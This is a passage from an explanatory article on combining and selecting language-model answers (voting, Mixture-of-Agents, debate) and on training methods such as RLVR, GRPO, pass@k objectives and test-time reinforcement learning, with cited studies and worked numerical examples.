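When Ai and colleagues applied the rule to language models, deriving the expected votes from past patterns of agreement, it did worse than a plain vote. They show why with an example of two models that are always right and two that guess between two options. When both guessers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied at two each. The rule then picks the guessers' answer, because their agreement is surprising, while the accurate models are expected to agree since they always do. In this example, the rule is right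 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a plain vote.

The *inverse* version calculates the expected number of votes for each answer if the other models had answered differently. It favours models that usually agree, and it is always right in the example. Among the real datasets, it beat the best single model by 0.1 points on UltraFeedback and 0.5 on ARMMAN, but scored 1.0 point lower on MMLU.

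Ai and colleagues object to the best single model as a baseline because identifying it requires labelled questions. This objection holds if the user has none. With 200 labelled questions, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about three points, which is small enough to rule out a much weaker model but not to rank close rivals. But the panels have an advantage in the number of replies. A vote by four models uses four replies and a vote by nine uses nine, while the best single model in the table had only one attempt. A fairer test would give that model the same number of attempts as the panel and take a vote over its answers.

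### Writing a new answer from all the replies

In a *Mixture-of-Agents*, several models answer a question, and another model reads all the answers and writes a new one. The process can repeat in further layers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that six open models in three layers won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length, while the best of the six won 51.3% alone. In this benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge chooses between a model's reply and a reference reply by GPT-4. Some configurations roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo at half the cost.

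The gain need not come from using different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept two layers and the same final writer but replaced the six models' replies with six replies from the strongest model. The win rate rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. A high win rate may partly reflect a style that the judge likes, so their tests with definite answers are more relevant here. These used three small models, one strong on general knowledge (MMLU), one on predicting what code does (CRUX) and one on mathematics (MATH):

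| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one reply | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures, general model writes the answer | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six replies from the best model, general model writes the answer | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Six replies from the best model, which also writes the answer | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

With the same number of calls, the best model's own replies beat every mixture on every benchmark. The mixtures did worse than a single reply from the specialist on code and mathematics. In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that quality and diversity both helped, but quality mattered more. When they combined the three benchmarks into one test, which should suit a mixture, two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with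 current ones.

The model that reads the replies can also favour answers that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Similarity still predicted higher grades after they corrected for accuracy.

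### Debate

In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and arguments, then keeps or revises its own. After a few rounds, many systems take a majority vote. The exchange can bring out a decisive argument that would have no effect in a vote on first answers. But a model may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree.

The evidence that debate beats simpler methods is thin. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a single model with a carefully designed prompt sometimes matched a discussion among several. Discussion helped mainly when the single model's prompt was inadequate. A debate among four models over three rounds takes 12 replies, so a fair test would compare it with 12 replies from the best model.

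Agreement at the end of a debate is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the models were shown one another's answers. If a three-to-one split becomes unanimous, the fourth vote is not independent. It is better to save the first answers and record which argument led a model to change its answer, since someone may be able to check that argument.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Suppose four models are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 4 or 6. Three answer 375 and one answers 333. All four add the 250 multiples of 4 to the 166 multiples of 6, then subtract to correct for numbers counted twice. Three subtract the 41 multiples of 24, because 4 × 6 is 24. The fourth correctly subtracts the 83 multiples of 12.

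A plain vote returns 375, and a weighted vote probably would too. If the three models that answered 375 are each 80% accurate and only these two answers are possible, the other model would need to be more than 98.5% accurate to outweigh them. That calculation assumes the models' errors are independent, but here the three models made the same mistake.

To see how much this matters, give the dissenter an accuracy of 0.9 and assume that its errors are unrelated to the others'. Assume also that the other three act as a single model on a share ρ of questions and independently on the rest, which makes ρ their error correlation. The chance that the dissenter is right, given a split of three to one against it, is then:

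| Error correlation among the three | Chance that the dissenter is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 42% |
| 0.39 | 54% |
| 0.56 | 61% |
| 1 | 69% |

The crossover is at a correlation of about 0.31, though other patterns of shared error with the same correlation would give different figures. The dissenter's accuracy matters as much as its independence. If three models with an accuracy of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.56 disagree with an independent model whose accuracy is 0.66, roughly as in Hossain and colleagues' panels, the dissenter is right about 9% of the time.

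Even a favourable calculation leaves considerable doubt, so the user still needs evidence about the particular question. Here the dissenter's method provides a quick test. The number 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24, so the majority has counted it twice. This settles the dispute regardless of the models' track records, as would a short program that counts the numbers. For a factual question, the equivalent would be a reliable source that only the dissenter had found.

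Asking the dissenter again would only rule out a slip, because a model can repeat a mistake as steadily as a correct answer.

When no direct check is available, the best evidence is how earlier splits of the same kind turned out. Using questions with known answers, the user can count how often this model was right when it disagreed with the same three. If it was right in 18 of 25 such cases, siding with it is reasonable, though its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. This count already reflects the models' accuracies and shared errors, so the user doesn't have to estimate either, but it applies only to questions similar to the ones tested.

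## Training a model to answer correctly on the first try

With a selector, the user pays for ten or a hundred replies to every new question, and then for judging them. Training moves this cost to the developer, who pays it once. The developer collects the model's occasional correct replies to questions with known answers, then adjusts the model to give such replies more often. If this works, the user needs only one reply per question.

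### Fine-tuning on the replies that pass

The simplest method is rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning:

1. Sample many replies to each training question.
2. Discard those that the answer key or the tests reject.
3. Train the model to assign a higher probability to the tokens of the remaining replies.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 64 samples contain about three correct replies. A model that learned to imitate only those replies would always answer that question correctly. At a success rate of 90%, 64 samples contain about 58 correct replies, so developers often cap the number used per question to stop easy questions from dominating the training data. A question with no correct replies adds nothing to that data. For questions the model had failed, STaR, an early version of the method from 2022, showed it the right answer and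 asked for reasoning that leads there.

A weak check does more damage in training than in selection, because the model learns from the wrong replies it accepts. At a success rate of 0.05, about two thirds of the training set would be wrong replies if it were filtered with the earlier check, which has a 10% false-positive rate.

The method can also reduce the variety of a model's replies by chance. If a model uses an unusual but valid approach in 2% of its correct replies, a set of 20 correct replies has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. Several rounds of sampling and training can therefore eliminate the approach, even though nothing penalises it.

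### Rewarding the better replies in a group

Fine-tuning on accepted replies ignores the failures. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses both. An automatic check gives each reply a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the probability of the successes and lowers that of the failures. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and gives each an *advantage*,

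(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In a group of 16, the advantages are:

| Correct replies | Advantage of each correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
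| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

GRPO strongly reinforces a lone correct reply in a group, so a model can learn quickly from rare successes, but only when the group contains one. If all 16 replies fail, their rewards all equal the group average and the model learns nothing from the question. At a success rate of 0.01, a group of 16 contains at least one correct reply 15% of the time. At 0.0001, it does so 0.16% of the time, or about once in 625 groups.

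Training therefore depends on coverage at the group size. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model produces no successful replies to reinforce on problems just beyond its reach, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that the model first needs some outside structure, which could come from easier versions of a problem, hints or a stronger model's solutions.

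### Base models that overtake their trained versions

If training can reinforce only what the model already produces, it may add no new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing coverage before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested two coding models and a model that reads images. They drew up to 1,024 replies per problem.

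The trained models did better than the original models with one sample, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. The pattern was the same for coding.

One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through a long GRPO run. The first two columns of results are for 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH that the researchers had kept out of training:

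| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in single-shot accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by about three points and coverage fell by more than four.

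Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. On 30 AIME problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once, and the RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The original model also assigned the RLVR-trained model's replies about the same probability as its own more typical replies. But a model of the same size trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had higher coverage than the original at every number of samples.

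This evidence does not fully support the claim that training adds nothing new. The comparison of probabilities used only two problems. In a published list of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed. With three of the six training algorithms compared, coverage on Omni-MATH at 256 samples matched the original's or exceeded it by at most 0.6 points. Training often reduces coverage, but the size of the loss depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

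### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that the original models' late successes are often right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They therefore use CoT-Pass@K, the version of coverage that also requires valid reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

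The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary coverage, the original model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the original model's training data.

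The trained model's lead was much less clear on the easier benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC23, because the original model solved most of those problems properly within a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers did not prepare it for physics problems with free-form answers.

Rewarding correct answers can also improve reasoning that nobody grades. Suppose a fifth of the replies contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, replies with sound reasoning then have an average advantage of +1.46, and those with faulty reasoning have −0.36. On average, training favours sound reasoning if it leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

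But a reply that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to produce reasoning that others can verify.

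The two sides also disagree about how often the original models reach correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the original model's replies with correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems with success rates below 5%, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six, and a seventh was unclear. This manual check covered very few problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more replies but relied on a small model's judgment, which they checked by hand on some of the hardest cases. Neither result rules out the other, since the two groups used different models. The objection about guessing is also weak for coding, where the tests are hard to pass by guessing.

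Requiring a minimum success rate on each problem changes the comparison between the original and trained models, even if no one reads the reasoning. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The original model had a success rate of at least 0.2 on 14.9% of the problems and at least 0.8 on 1.1%. Training with KL-Cov raised these figures to 33.6% and 23.3%. The other four training methods also beat the original at both thresholds. A trained model can therefore have lower coverage at thousands of samples and still solve far more problems at a rate that a user would notice.

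### Longer training and the evidence from 2026

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. Wen and colleagues report that it found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. They also cite a 2025 study of the AceReason-Nemotron models, which found gains in coverage up to 1,024 samples and a persistent lead on recent coding problems.

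Coverage fell in the 450-step run, so more steps are not enough on their own. Long runs can also break down. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which scores on programming contest problems suddenly dropped. Training of this kind often penalises the model for moving too far from a *reference policy*, a stored earlier copy of itself. The researchers restored stability by replacing the reference policy and resetting the optimiser, the part of the software that tracks recent updates. Replacing the reference policy also lets the model move further from where it started.

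In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test more cleanly whether training can produce something new. They invented four algebraic systems, presented as puzzles about things like knitting patterns and cipher machines, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained the models only on single operations and tested them on problems that required two to five operations in a row.

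Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. This happens because improvements on individual steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes them 17% of the time. Training can therefore make a long problem solvable without rewarding a solution to it, which reduces the dependence on coverage.

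Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. The example is also consistent with the model already having the capability but rarely succeeding. With a success rate of 0.24%, a model would have a 73% chance of no successes in 128 attempts but a 91% chance of at least one in 1,000. The training that produced the gains also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost little.

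Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether training only sharpens the original distribution. They raised the probability of each of the original model's possible replies to the fourth power and rescaled, which makes likely replies more likely. Sampling this way gave the original models only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. On AIME, the method did no better overall than greedy decoding. It also left more replies without a final answer, so a longer token limit might have helped.

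A different intervention worked much better. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own replies but, wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-shot accuracy. Coverage on 120 AIME problems was:

| Samples | Before training | After training | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
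| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The original model caught up again, but only at 256 samples. Guessing may account for some of that, since only final answers were graded and 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to about 23% of AIME problems. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant at 256 samples, but its lead over the original is not. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training creates solutions the original model could not reach.

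The crossover that Yue and colleagues found also appears in newer models, at least when the grader checks only answers. There is less support for the claim that training merely amplifies whole solutions already in the model, because literal sharpening explains only a small part of the gain, and improving single steps can turn a problem with no observed successes into one that the model usually solves. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used much less training than the leading laboratories can run, so they do not establish a limit for current frontier models.

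### Accuracy and variety

Training for accuracy on the first try rewards a model for repeating whatever works. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' model produced 15.6 different openings on average in 16 replies to an AIME problem. After training, it produced 3.2, and most replies began in much the same way. The number of distinct final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. A model that seldom tries another approach gains less from extra samples when its usual approach fails.

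When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. The hybrid kept more of the variety at almost the same single-shot accuracy, so improving accuracy does not have to reduce variety this much. But the hybrid has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful for experiments than in a product.

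Developers can instead train for pass@k directly, by rewarding the model when at least one of k replies succeeds. This can lower pass@1, for a reason that Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, work out. For a question with success rate p, the pass@k objective pushes in exactly the same direction as the pass@1 objective, but multiplies the size of the push by

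k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 10, this factor is 9.1 at a success rate of 0.01 and 0.02 at a success rate of 0.5. Hard questions therefore count hundreds of times as much as moderately easy ones.

There would be no conflict if the model learned each question separately. But all questions share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another, which Barakat and colleagues call negative prompt interference. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard question from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.80 to 0.75:

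| Average over the two questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 42.5% | 41.0% |
| Pass@10 | 70.1% | 75.8% |

Ten attempts at the easy question are almost certain to include a success even after the model gets worse at it, so pass@10 barely falls. Barakat and colleagues prove that training for pass@k conflicts with training for pass@1 when the questions with the largest weights tend to be those whose improvement lowers average accuracy. Hard questions that share useful steps with easy ones don't cause this conflict. Training for pass@k makes sense for a system that can reliably check every reply, while training for pass@1 is better for someone who will see only one.

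### Training without an answer key

A model can also train on its own judgments. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), by Huang, Block and colleagues, describes this as *sharpening*. In the simplest version, the model generates several replies, scores them by the probability it assigns to each, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. It can then produce in one reply what previously took a search through many. In their theory, this version also depends on coverage, because it works well only if the original model gives enough probability to the replies it would score highest.

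Sharpening makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, whether or not they are correct. The result also depends on whether the sharpening applies to whole replies or to final answers. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer through ten different replies, each with probability 0.03, and one wrong reply has probability 0.10. The correct answer then wins a vote over final answers by three to one. But sharpening the replies, by raising each one's probability to the fourth power, makes the wrong reply about 12 times as likely as all ten correct ones together.

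*Test-time reinforcement learning*, introduced by Zuo and colleagues in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model using a majority vote over its own answers. The method samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the replies that match it. Because this needs no labels, the model can train on the same questions it has to answer.

With large enough groups, this would teach the model to always give its most common answer to each of the two invented questions from the beginning. It would then always get Question 2 right and Question 1 wrong, so single-shot accuracy would double but coverage would fall by almost half.

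The damage on Question 1 is also harder to notice after training, because nearly all the replies give the same wrong answer. A user can no longer see that the replies disagree and look for another method, and there is no correct reply left for a scorer or a check to find.

Zuo and colleagues point out that many rewards are still right when the majority is wrong. On Question 1, the nine rare wrong answers make up 45% of the replies and correctly get no reward. But the correct answer also gets no reward, and the common mistake gets a full one, so the update still pushes the model towards that mistake. Training on other questions might counteract this. Zuo and colleagues report that their trained models became more accurate than the original models' votes, which means lessons from some questions carried over to others. A developer needs a separate set of questions with known answers to tell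 whether this is happening.

### What the training reveals about the earlier model

Suppose a model is asked whom a little-known person married, and it gives ten names equally often, one of them correct. Reinforcement learning with the answer key will teach it to give the correct name every time. This does not show that the model could identify the right answer before training, because it gave that name no more often than the other nine until it was rewarded for it. Success on the training questions may therefore come partly from the answer key.

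Improvement on new questions is better evidence, because training did not use the answers to those questions. Some of that improvement clearly draws on abilities the model already had. Zhang and colleagues made their untrained model begin every reply with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so it can only have helped the model use what it had already learned. Part of the increase on MATH-500 from 34.5% to 74.4% may have a similar explanation, since Yue and colleagues note that untrained models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no examples.

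But the first word accounts for only a third of the gain. The trained model's later choices added more, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules made the untrained model worse. The trained model has apparently become better at deciding what to write at particular points in a solution. As with the multi-step algebra problems, it depends partly on definitions whether this is new knowledge or better use of old knowledge.

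A developer can investigate whether training added a new ability by sampling the earlier model many times on new problems, with a good prompt, and reading the reasoning in any correct replies. If the earlier model produces a sound solution three times in 1,000, training has made a rare success common. If it fails all 1,000 times, its success rate could still have been as high as 0.3%. A rate of 60% after training would be at least a 200-fold improvement, whether or not one calls the ability new.
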